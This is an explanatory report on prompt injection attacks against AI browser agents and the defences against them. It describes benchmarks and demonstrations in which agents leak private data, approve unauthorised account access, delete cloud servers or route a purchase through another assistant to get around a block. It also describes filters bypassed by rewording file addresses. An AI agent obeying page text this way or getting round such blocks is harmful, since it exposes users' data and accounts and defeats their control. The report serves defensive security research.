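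The engine's origin check gives the same result every time, however the attacker phrases the request, whereas a model may refuse an injection on one attempt and follow it on another. If an agent resists a certain injection 99 times in 100, the attacker can still expect about ten victims for every thousand people who ask about the page. Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks some of these attacks on AI browsers will probably persist.

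The same-origin policy has never stopped a user from pasting a password into a fake login page, and an agent adds to the risk of such tricks. Kohlbrenner says that attacks on agents are to some extent similar to those used on people, but that agents also fall for some that people would not. For example, an agent can obey hidden text in an email, which an ordinary user cannot see. The agent also reads and types in seconds, often in a tab the user isn't watching.

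### How often do agents leak data?

Wang and colleagues used SOPBench, a benchmark they published in June 2026, to measure how often agents carry private data from one site to another. Each test pairs a source page containing private information with a destination page where that information could leak. The ten kinds of source page imitate an online shop, a bank, an airline, email, a calendar, a messaging service, a human resources portal, a document store, a health insurer and a pharmacy. The five kinds of destination page imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms.

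In each run, the user first gives the agent an ordinary task that involves private data on the source page. The user then moves to the destination page and sets another ordinary task, such as replying to a post, which leads the agent to an injection the attacker has placed there. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker had asked for.

The researchers wrote some of the injections by hand and generated the rest with an automated search. In the search, one AI model proposed wordings, the browser ran them, and another model scored the results and explained the failures so that the first could try again. They tested BrowserOS, Comet, Atlas, and two older research agents, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. They ran each of the 50 pairings 100 times on BrowserOS and the two research agents, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate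 by hand.

Under the hand-written attacks, BrowserOS running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked data at rates from 3% to 100%, with the lowest rate for data from the human resources portal going to Reddit. On Google Forms, the rate was 100% for nine of the ten kinds of source page. The average across all ten was about 20% on Reddit and 98% on Google Forms. A form is probably the easiest place to attack because the agent's job there is to fill in boxes, so a box for personal details looks like part of the work.

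The low figures are not very reassuring. With injections generated by the search, the average for Reddit rose from 20% to over half, and the leak rate from the human resources portal rose from 3% to 49%. An attacker who can test attacks on the same browser could run a similar search.

BrowserOS, which is built on Chromium, leaked insurance data to Reddit in 72% of runs with OpenAI's older o3 model and in 7% with GPT-5.4, both under hand-written attacks. The browser stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model rather than the engine.

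Three runs are too few to give a rate for any single pairing on Comet or Atlas. An agent that leaks half the time has a one-in-eight chance of leaking in all three. The totals are more reliable. Across all the published results, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each total has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so both products leaked in roughly two-thirds of runs, whichever model they used.

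Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS with no attacker. They put a source page in a frame inside a destination page and had the user ask for a summary of the whole page, written into a text box on that page. With all three models they tried, BrowserOS copied data from the frame into the outer page every time. When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, with no injection, it never leaked data.

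The frame result is less serious than it sounds. The user asked for a summary of everything on the page, so an assistant that included the frame was arguably following instructions. Wang and colleagues count it as a violation because the user never asked to move data between origins. On the real web, a bank or an insurer would usually prevent this by blocking its pages from loading in a frame. The result from separate visits matters more for everyday use, because it suggests that agents do not carry data from one task into the next unless somebody prompts them to.

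#### What synthetic pages can show

GPT-5.4 wrote most of the pages in SOPBench and filled them with invented personal data. SOPBench could therefore run thousands of attacks without exposing anyone's real data or posting stolen data on a real site. It could also keep the pages the same while changing the browser or the model, which makes its comparisons between models believable.

The leaks do not seem to be explained by the artificial look of the imitation pages. In a smaller test on saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked in 40% to 98% of runs. Some pairings leaked more often than on the imitation pages, and some less often.

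The benchmark does not measure how often a user would lose data in a normal week. In every run the agent had just handled private information, and the injection asked for exactly that information. A real attacker who posts a comment on Reddit doesn't know whether the next reader has just used a pharmacy site or a calendar. The benchmark's saved pages also have no moderators, who might delete the comment on the live site. On the other hand, the strict scoring counted a partial leak as no leak, even though three out of four digits of a card's security code would help a thief. The rates are best read as the chance that an attack works once a well-aimed injection reaches an agent that holds the data.

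### Approving access that nobody asked for

Besides leaking data once, an agent can grant access that continues after it has finished. Many services let a user connect an outside application to their account by pressing an approval button on a consent screen, commonly through the OAuth standard. Criminals already trick people into approving malicious applications this way. Hossen's October 2026 study tested whether a note on an unrelated page could get an agent to approve such a connection.

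In the main scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The attacker has added a two-sentence note that presents an access review as an unfinished step and links to it. The agent follows the link to another origin and approves an outside application's access to the account. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a guide lists. The attacker's note supplies a web address, and the agent registers it to receive the account's future billing events.

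Hossen ran both with browser-use, an open-source framework, driving a headless Chromium browser with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With no defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 registrations). When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, the agent did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs. The agent went ahead with the attacks even though the consent page displayed a code containing the word "privileged" and, in one version, asked the reader to review the details before approving.

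Hossen then added a rule to the agent's instructions that only the user's task, not text on web pages, could authorise an approval. Seven of ten attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. With the same rule, only one attack in ten had succeeded on an earlier version of the test pages, which used standard consent wording and marked the injected note as untrusted in the page's code. The two versions differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but a company that tests its defences on pages with such labels may greatly overestimate them.

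The agent here is a confused deputy, a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another, without checking that the authority was meant for that target. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user who was not allowed to touch that file told the compiler to save its output there, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Similarly, a browser agent acts with the user's session, and the page chooses what the agent approves.

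Two established web defences do not stop this attack. The first prevents clickjacking, in which a site hides a genuine approval button inside a frame and tricks the user into clicking it. The service can refuse to appear in frames, but this has no effect here because the agent opens the consent page directly. The second blocks forged requests by checking that each request came from the service's own form. The agent uses that form, so its request passes.

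The service can still block these attacks if it has the details of what the user asked for. Hossen gave the test server the details of each task in advance and had it reject any approval that did not match. The server blocked all 70 attacks, although the agent sent the forbidden request every time and often tried again. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who trusted that summary might then approve it themselves.

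The 73 out of 73 result needs some qualification. The test server had no login step and did not ask for a password or second factor before the approval, as a real service may do for sensitive access. The main experiment used one wording of the note in each scenario and placed it in plain view. In smaller tests on the earlier pages, GPT-5.4 approved access in four of ten runs. When Hossen used a less direct note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in four of ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none. When the user's task named one account and the page asked for another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong one in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight.

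### What the Black Hat demonstrations reached

Most of the experiments so far used test pages. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on real accounts and live services at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The research covered Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Zenity (2026) had disclosed the first attack, against Comet, on March 3. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* lists what each agent did.

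| Product | One way in | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Sent out the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and helped take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Comet | A calendar invitation | Read files on the computer and took over the user's 1Password vault |
| Atlas | A link under a social media post | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account |
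| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | False entries in the browsing history | Leaked the user's private browsing history |

On Comet, Gemini and Edge, the attacks also reached localhost, the address a computer uses for programs running on itself. Developers keep databases and coding tools there, which often trust any request from the same machine. Through them, Comet and Gemini each gave the attacker control of the computer. To get that control through a bug in Chromium's engine, an attacker would need a chain of exploits to escape the sandbox, but the agent used a program that was already outside it.

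Zenity describes the attacks as "0Click", which is accurate only in the sense that the victim never has to click anything malicious. In the main demonstrations, the victim still has to give the agent a task, such as summarising the inbox or accepting an invitation. The attack through browsing history takes one click, by the user or the agent. Zenity also says that no exploits were involved, which is fair with respect to the engine, but the attack on Claude used more than plain text. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains that the agent loaded what looked like an ordinary software package from a server the attacker controlled, and the package ran the attacker's code in the user's signed-in pages.

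Zenity has a commercial interest in these findings, and it announced $125 million in new funding the same week. Its summary of the attacks gives no success rates, so a demonstration may have taken many attempts. The vendors' responses support its main claim, though. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the companies issued fixes, while others replied that the behaviour was intended. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic classified the reports it received in December 2025 and January 2026 as "informative" and OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report, but neither had patched the attacks when the article was published. In *PleaseFix*, an outline of the research, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) also calls these products' permissions "design choices, not vulnerabilities".

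Two of the attacks also show how an agent can get around a rule that blocks only one way of doing something. Atlas would not press the final purchase button on Amazon, so it asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order, using the victim's card and the attacker's address. Perplexity responded to the attack on Comet by blocking the agent from opening files on the user's computer. Zenity got past the block twice, each time by writing the file's address in a form the filter did not recognise.

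## Which protections does an agent need, and where must they be built?

An AI company can defend its agent in four places. It can train the model to ignore instructions in web pages, add checks to the agent layer, have the browser restrict the sites that the agent may read or act on, and change the engine so that the agent knows more about who wrote each part of a page. Its options depend partly on whether it ships an extension, a Chromium-based browser or its own engine, but less than one would expect from the debate about engines.

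| Defence | Can an extension provide it? | Can a Chromium-based browser? | Does it need a new engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist injections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screen pages and check actions with AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit the sites an agent may read and act on | Yes, but only in the extension's own code | Yes, and the browser process can enforce it | No |
| Track which site each piece of data came from | Yes | Yes | No |
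| Record which script wrote each part of a page | Partly, with a script that hostile pages could tamper with | Yes, by adding to Chromium's engine | No |

### Training the model to resist

Training protects an agent equally well in any browser. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model, covers 129 browsing scenarios that Anthropic's models never saw in training. Professional attackers supplied the injections, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent was certain to see them, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario, 1,290 in all. The table gives the results for models that could reason before acting.

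| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |

Opus 5 was about eight times as resistant to attacks as Opus 4.8. But about 30 times as many attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

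Even a low success rate is a problem, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for about the same chance. On the web, every agent that opens a hostile page gives the attacker another attempt without further effort.

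Real attempts are not independent. The 3.70% rate for Opus 5 is about 48 successes. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of the 129. They succeeded in only 11, where they worked more than 40% of the time, and always failed in the other 118. A user who meets a random attack is therefore safer than the formula predicts, but an attacker who can test many attacks and keep the best one can succeed more often than the average rate.

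Anthropic points out that its attackers had advantages real ones usually lack, since they could work directly on the test scenarios and make many attempts unnoticed. This argument is reasonable for a private deployment but less convincing for a consumer product, because an attacker can install the same extension and practise on their own account.

Repeated attempts have also made attacks more likely to succeed in other tests. VentureBeat reported figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, where the model controls a graphical interface through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

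Attack success rates also go out of date as attacks improve. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards, against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. In August 2026, Anthropic published results for the same model against stronger attacks from professionals. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% of attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 17.6% without them. Anthropic had also changed other test settings, so the 1.4% and 16.7% rates aren't exactly comparable. But a user who chose the product in 2025 because of the 1.4% rate would have been relying on a test against weaker attacks.

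Models from different companies differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes, and other developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models, in coding, computer use and tool use. The probability that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the gap is large. The results also confirm that repeated attempts are not independent. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would give about 38% over 15 independent attempts, nearly twice the measured rate.

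Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation but is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

### Checks around the model

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome shows that an extension can add protections without any help from the browser's maker. It adds two checks, and an attack has to get past both. When the model reads a page, detectors that Anthropic calls probes scan the content and warn the model of any likely injection. A separate classifier then compares each action the model is about to take, such as opening a site or typing text, with what the user asked for, and blocks actions that don't match.

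When the two checks were used together, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 (last column of the table above). Anthropic ran these tests in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which can use the same browser connection. On Anthropic's current evaluation, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios that the company considers low-severity.

No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it does not mean zero risk. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. The scenarios also include only attacks that Anthropic's attackers thought of.

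Screening pages is harder than the result suggests, at least for detectors that outsiders can test. Wang and colleagues tried five published detectors on benchmark pages containing injections and on clean pages from the real web, and none did well on both. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the pages with injections but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the kind of site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the pages with injections. The five detectors did not include Anthropic's probes.

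False alarms matter because most pages are harmless. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection and a detector flags 30% of clean pages, the detector will raise about 300 false alarms for every real attack. A browser that blocked every flagged page would be unusable, which is probably why Anthropic uses its probes only to make the model more suspicious and uses the classifier for blocking.

According to Anthropic, the classifier can see the latest screenshot. This helps it notice, for example, that a button marked "Continue" is on a page that grants access to an account. But this is also a weakness, because any text in the screenshot, including an attacker's, reaches the classifier too.

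### How Chrome limits its agent

Google made the opposite choice. In the design for Chrome's agent that Parker described in December 2025, the model that checks actions never sees the page. For example, a user might ask Chrome to buy the ingredients for a recipe.

A Gemini model called the planner reads the recipe and proposes the next action, such as opening a grocer's site. Google trains the planner on known attacks and marks page content so that the planner prioritizes the user's instructions, but assumes a page may still mislead it.

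A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, then examines the proposal. It receives only a description of the action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the goal is to buy groceries, it should allow the agent to open a grocer's site but not the user's mail. When the critic vetoes an action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try another. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user. Because the critic doesn't read the page, the attacker can't address it directly.

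The browser also keeps two lists of origins for the session, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read pages from origins on the read-only list, and can also click and type on pages from origins on the read-writable list. Here the recipe site needs to be on the read-only list and the grocer on the read-writable list. A separate gating function, which sees no web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task, and the planner can't add an origin without its approval. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't send that frame to the model.

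Another check covers the addresses that the model writes, since an address can carry stolen data. Chrome limits these to known, public addresses, using a fixed rule that does not depend on a model. This should stop Trail of Bits' trick of putting private data in a made-up subdomain, but it may not stop leaks through search terms, because an agent has to be able to search.

Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm sensitive steps. It asks before the agent opens a site on a list that includes banking and medical sites, and before the agent signs in with a password saved in Chrome, which the model never receives. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", so confirmation of these steps depends partly on a model recognising when to pause. The attack on Atlas in which Amazon's shopping assistant placed the order shows how an agent can complete a purchase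 without pressing the purchase button.

#### What the design would stop

The lists would prevent the attack in which an advertisement on a webmail page gets the agent to type the user's mail into a form. The advertisement's origin would be on neither list, so the injection would not reach the model, and even if it did, the agent could not type into the form.

The critic would help with some of Hossen's approval attacks but not all. It would help in the main scenario, where the user wanted only a summary, because approving an outside application's access has nothing to do with a summary. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a guide listed, and registering the attacker's address looks like one of those tasks. The critic is hard to fool because it never sees the page, but this also means it can't read the guide to find out who added the task.

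Chrome's first version of these protections tracked only the read-writable list, so it could prevent an agent from typing into an unrelated site but did not separately limit what the agent could read. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in January and February 2026, Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other sites when asked for a summary. This is less harmful if the agent can't type what it read into the attacker's page, but that page may well be on the read-writable list if the user asked the agent to fill in a form there.

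The two researchers also question how Chrome decides that an origin is relevant, and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Their doubt is fair, because a model judges which origins are relevant to what the user wanted, and the fixed rules only enforce its judgement. Zenity's attack is another reason for caution. It used false entries in the browsing history to make Gemini in Chrome delete servers, and Zenity presented it eight months after Google described its defences.

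#### What a browser can do that an extension cannot

An extension could include a critic like Google's, since the critic needs only the user's request and the proposed action. The extension could also keep lists of allowed origins and refuse to send the model content from any others. Anthropic already lets company administrators restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains.

An extension enforces its limits in its own code, so a mistake there can remove them, because the user has already given the extension access to every site. Chromium's browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer belongs to. A browser that puts the agent's lists in that process can enforce them even if the agent layer has a bug. A browser maker also controls the password manager, so it can sign in for the agent without giving the agent the password.

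Google built all of this on Chrome's existing engine, and a company with a Chromium-based browser could do the same. Google will also pay outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of the agent's security boundaries. That is much less than the $250,000 it has offered for a full exploit chain, but more than most makers of agentic browsers could offer researchers.

### A rule based on what the agent has read

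Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs no judgement about relevance. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, including pages that the agent's tools load. Attached files count as origins of their own. What the agent may do next depends on the length of the list:

- With no origin on it, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it may send requests only to that origin.
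- With two or more, it may send no requests at all, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

This protection is simple enough to check by reading the code, and it holds even if a prompt injection controls the model completely. An attacker's page can make the agent send requests back to the attacker, but only if the agent has read nothing else, because reading anything else stops it from sending requests.

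The rule also stops ordinary work. In the recipe example, the list starts empty, so the agent can open the recipe site. That site goes on the list, and from then on the agent may contact only that site, so it can't open the grocer's. Comparing the price of a kettle at two shops also fails, when the agent tries to open the second shop's site.

Web search is even harder to handle. Trail of Bits would treat it as a source of several origins and allow it only while the list is empty. Taken literally, this rule would let an agent search for kettles and describe the results, but not then open any of them.

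A user could get around this by copying the ingredients into a new conversation, where they would count as the user's own words. That is safe, but the user would have to move the data between sites, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. The rule would suit an agent that only answers questions about the current page or works inside a single company system.

For longer tasks, Trail of Bits points to CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that Parker also names as an influence on Chrome's critic. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan, and the other processes untrusted content but has no tools. Each piece of data carries a record of its sources and of who may receive it, and ordinary code checks this record before any tool runs. In the recipe example, the first model would plan to extract a list of ingredients, search for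 each one at the grocer, and add it to the basket. A hostile recipe page could put the wrong ingredient on the list, but could not add a step that opens the user's mail. However, the first model has to plan without seeing the pages, which is a limitation on the web because the right next step often depends on what the last page contained.

### Labelling data by its source

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, is more permissive. It lets the agent visit as many sites as it likes and checks only where the data goes when the agent types. It works in four stages:

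1. **Labelling.** Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores what it read in a database with the page's origin as a label.
2. **Propagation.** When the agent produces something new from that data, such as a summary or a total, the new item takes the labels of everything that went into it.
3. **Checking.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard finds the labels of the text and compares them with the origin of the page. If any label differs, it stops the agent.
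4. **Confirmation.** A pop-up names the origins involved, and the agent types the text only if the user approves.

Suppose the agent reads a prescription on a pharmacy's site, checks the user's calendar, and works out when the user should order a refill. That date has two labels, one for the pharmacy and one for the calendar. If an injection on Reddit gets the agent to include the date in a reply, the pop-up appears because neither label matches Reddit's origin. The pop-up also appears if the agent enters the date in the user's calendar, because the pharmacy's label doesn't match the calendar's origin, even though the user probably wanted the agent to do this.

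On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the leak rate in BrowserOS fell from the high levels of the original tests to 0.00, with and without an attacker. They also ran four sets of ordinary tasks five times each and found no significant drop in how many BrowserOS completed. The tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. With GPT-5.4 on one set, for example, the average time rose from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds. The tasks also use more of the model, which makes them more expensive to run.

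#### Do labels survive a paraphrase?

A browser can label exact copies of text by matching them with the original, but this fails when an agent rewrites what it reads, as it often does. SOPGuard handles rewritten text by asking the agent's own model which earlier items it used. Giving every new item the labels of everything in the history would be safer, but after visiting a second site, the agent could hardly type anything without triggering the pop-up.

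Wang and colleagues tested the model's answers separately. They had the agent read pages from 2 to 10 origins, then gave it three successive prompts, each of which could build on earlier results. People worked out the correct labels by hand. The score was the number of labels shared by the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the right answer is a bank and an airline and the model names only the bank, the score is one half. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 however many origins were involved. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse, and SOPGuard may not work well with weaker models.

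Some labelling errors do no harm. If data from a bank and an airline loses its airline label and the agent types it into Reddit, the bank label still triggers the pop-up. An error is dangerous when it leaves the data with no label, or with only the label of the page where the agent is typing.

In another test, the injection also tried to cause that error by persuading the model that the text came only from the attacker's page. Over 100 sampled cases, hand-written injections of this kind hardly raised the leak rate, and an automated search raised it slightly after many more attempts. The attacker has to fool the same model into both leaking the data and mislabelling it, which is harder than causing the leak alone, but the defence still depends partly on the model it is meant to protect.

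The leak rate of 0.00 is also weak evidence about paraphrased data, because the benchmark counts only exact copies as leaks. A card number spelled out in words would not count. The evidence that SOPGuard catches rewritten data comes from the labelling test, which had no attacker.

#### How often would users have to confirm?

Wang and colleagues do not count an approved transfer as a violation, because the user has authorised it, so the rate would be 0.00 even if users approved every pop-up without reading it. In practice, SOPGuard's protection depends on how often the pop-up appears and how carefully people answer it.

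Many useful tasks move data between sites. SOPGuard runs its check each time the agent types, so a recipe with 12 ingredients could mean 12 pop-ups if the agent searches for each one at the grocer. A browser could remember the first answer, but an injection on the destination page could then misuse that approval. For example, if a user approves sending a delivery address from a shop's site to a friend on Discord, an injected instruction there might get the agent to send the card number too. Both come from the same origin, and the label records where data came from, not whether the user meant to send it.

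Wang and colleagues describe the check for tools that type text into pages. In Trail of Bits' attacks, the agent leaks data by opening an address, which calls for a different check, such as the one Chrome applies to addresses. In Hossen's attack, the agent clicks an approval button and types nothing, so labels would not catch that attack either.

The approaches fail in different ways on the recipe task, which suggests that a browser could usefully combine them.

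| Rule | What happens when the agent takes the ingredients to the grocer | What happens if the recipe page tells the agent to post the user's mail on a third site |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' rule | The agent can't open the grocer's site | The agent can't open the mail or the third site |
| Chrome's two lists | It goes ahead, with a confirmation at payment | Neither the mail nor the third site should be on a list |
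| SOPGuard | The user confirms before the agent types the ingredients | The user gets a pop-up that names the mail site and the third site |

None of the three requires changes to Blink or V8. Wang and colleagues changed the tools that BrowserOS gives its agent for reading pages and typing into them. The Claude in Chrome extension has tools for the same tasks, so an extension could add the labels too.

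### Who wrote this button?

All of these rules treat an origin as if one party had written everything on the page, but real pages contain code and text from many companies. A shop may load a script from an advertising network that adds a "Buy now" button to the shop's page. The button then has the shop's origin, although the shop didn't write it.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) measured how much of a web page comes from third parties, using the landing pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026. Browsers usually determine an element's origin from the frame it sits in and where it loads files from. By that method, 10% of the elements on an average page came from third parties. When Iqbal also recorded which script had created or changed each element, the figure was 22.7%. The usual method missed nearly 60% of all third-party elements and about 90% of third-party text boxes.

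Chrome can keep the planner from seeing frames from unrelated origins, but it treats text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the page as the site's own, so the planner reads it. SOPGuard's labels have the same limitation because they record the page's origin, not the author of each sentence.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, builds on how browsers treat page elements. A link can open a page and a form can send data, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever text it contains. An agent that reads the whole page as one piece of text loses this distinction, so text in a paragraph can prompt it to click something elsewhere. INTACT restores the distinction in three steps.

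As the page loads, a script records who created or modified each element and what the element can do. INTACT then gives the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of the operations chosen so far, which contains no text from the page. The model decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click, type or select. Ordinary code then carries out the action on that element only, if the element allows it. If a third party created or changed the element, the code asks the user first.

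In this arrangement, a paragraph that tells the agent to press another button has no effect, because the model is deciding only about that paragraph, which can't be pressed.

Iqbal tested the design against the worst case by telling the model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, to obey any injected instructions. Iqbal inserted an attack into 1,091 of the pages and compared INTACT with an ordinary agent that reads the whole page at once. The ordinary agent followed the attack in 73.1% of cases. In INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got past the model, and those could at most lead to a request for the user's consent.

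How often attacks succeeded depended heavily on their kind. Of 545 attacks that asked the agent to act on another element, 8 succeeded. Of 546 that asked it to type data from the page into the attacker's own box, 132 succeeded, because an attacker's box or "Continue" button can look like the next step of a form. Even then, the model never copied the data, because it could not see the data while deciding about the box.

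These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's, because Iqbal's model was trying to obey the attacker. They show what is left when training has failed completely, which makes them more useful for deciding what to build outside the model.

#### What the protection costs

Users would see few interruptions. On the same pages without attacks, INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of 1,091 tasks. More than half of those involved cookie notices from outside companies. Another 22 arose because a site loaded its own files from a second domain, which a better list of company domains could fix.

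The effect on ability is harder to judge. A model rated plans it had written for both agents, and in 3.7% of tasks only the ordinary agent's plan was adequate. But it also rated 10% of INTACT's plans as clearly inadequate, against 4.9% of the ordinary agent's, and was undecided on about a third of each agent's plans. Nobody carried the plans out. An agent that looks at one element at a time also can't compare two prices, so it can't find the cheapest flight unless another part of the system compares them.

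INTACT is also slow. Planning one page took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary agent, and cost about twice as much. Iqbal estimates that running some of the model's decisions in parallel would reduce the time to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The delay might be acceptable for an agent working in the background, but not when the user is waiting for the result.

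INTACT's definition of a third party leaves out visitors who post on a site, though their posts are one of the most common ways to attack an agent. INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server sends, so a Reddit comment counts as Reddit's content even though a stranger wrote it. The comment still couldn't make the agent click anything else on the page, but if the model decided to click a link in the comment, INTACT would not ask the user. A browser would need the site's help, or a model's prediction, to tell the site's own text from its visitors' text.

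### Where the engine can help

INTACT runs on ordinary Chromium. Its recording script works inside the page, and an extension could probably insert a similar one. But the script has no more power than the page's own scripts, so a hostile script could alter it and make the elements it adds look like the site's own. Iqbal assumes that pages will not do this and suggests moving the recording into the browser, where pages can't reach it.

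This is the only defence here that clearly improves with a change to the engine. Blink creates each element and V8 runs the script that requested it, so together they already have the information about which script requested which element. They would have to keep that information and pass it to the agent layer.

A new engine could include this from the start, but a company can also add it to Chromium. Iqbal cites three projects as precedents. Brave's PageGraph records how scripts build a page. AdGraph, a research system for blocking advertisements and trackers, does the same and slows page loading only slightly. Researchers kept VisibleV8, a modified V8 that records what scripts do, working across ten versions of Chrome with little difficulty. The work must be repeated for every release, and Google now releases a new main version of Chrome every two weeks. A small patch that only records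 events should be much easier to maintain than a rewritten part of Blink or V8. A company could also offer the patch to the Chromium project. If Google accepted it, Google would maintain the code, and every Chromium-based browser could use it.

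## Do agents need a browser of their own?

Companies that build browsers for agents do it mainly to save money. An agent comparing prices at a hundred shops could use a hundred browsers at once, and every copy of Chromium takes up memory before it has opened a page. Martinho and colleagues, who built Cloudflare's Kitesurf, argue that giving each agent its own Chromium costs too much. They say an agent doesn't need tabs, themes or smooth scrolling, and can work with a page that looks slightly wrong. It needs many sessions that start and stop quickly, and content that takes up few tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

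Lightpanda, a start-up whose browser has the same name, began with a similar complaint. Its founders had scraped millions of web pages a day and struggled with the cost of running Chrome, according to Lightpanda's *The first browser for machines, not humans*. Lightpanda's *Why build a new browser?* argues that anything less than a tenfold improvement would not justify the complexity of a new engine.

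Agents don't need a new browser engine to get structured content. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the Browser Run service, which uses Chromium by default, can return a page as Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links) or as an accessibility tree (the outline of headings, links and buttons that browsers prepare for screen readers). With either format, the model doesn't have to read raw code or interpret a screenshot. The case for a new engine therefore depends on memory, processor time and how quickly a session starts.

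### How Kitesurf works

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its servers. Each one runs in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of V8 with its own memory. Many isolates can share one operating-system process, so they start faster and need less memory than full processes do. Kitesurf consists of Workers with four different jobs:

- The Engine takes commands from the agent and stores the state of the session. It accepts the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface through which automation tools control Chrome, so those tools need almost no changes.
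- SandboxOutbound fetches the page, its images and anything its scripts request. No other component that handles the page can reach the internet.
- PageScript reads the page's code and runs its scripts. Each page gets a new isolate, and so does each frame that Chromium would put in a separate process.
- PageRenderer draws the page as an image or a PDF.

Every component except the Engine is disposable. If PageRenderer stalls, the Engine can kill it and start another without losing the session. Each session starts with nothing left over from earlier tasks.

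The single gateway, SandboxOutbound, is the most interesting part of the design for security. A page's scripts run in the same isolate as Kitesurf's own code for that page, much as Blink and V8 share a renderer process in Chromium, so a hostile script might tamper with any check made there. SandboxOutbound makes its checks in a different isolate. It keeps each page's cookies separate, enforces CORS (the rules under which a server can let scripts from other origins read its responses), and blocks any request that breaks its policy. Chromium's browser process does a similar job for renderers, but it also does much else, and a component that only fetches things is easier to get right.

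Cloudflare built much of its new browser, Kitesurf, from existing software. Blitz, an open-source engine written in Rust, reads the page's code, then lays out and paints the page. Stylo, which handles style sheets, comes from Firefox. V8 runs the scripts, but for security reasons Workers don't let a script run text as code while the page is open. Kitesurf passes such text to Boa, a slower JavaScript engine written in Rust.

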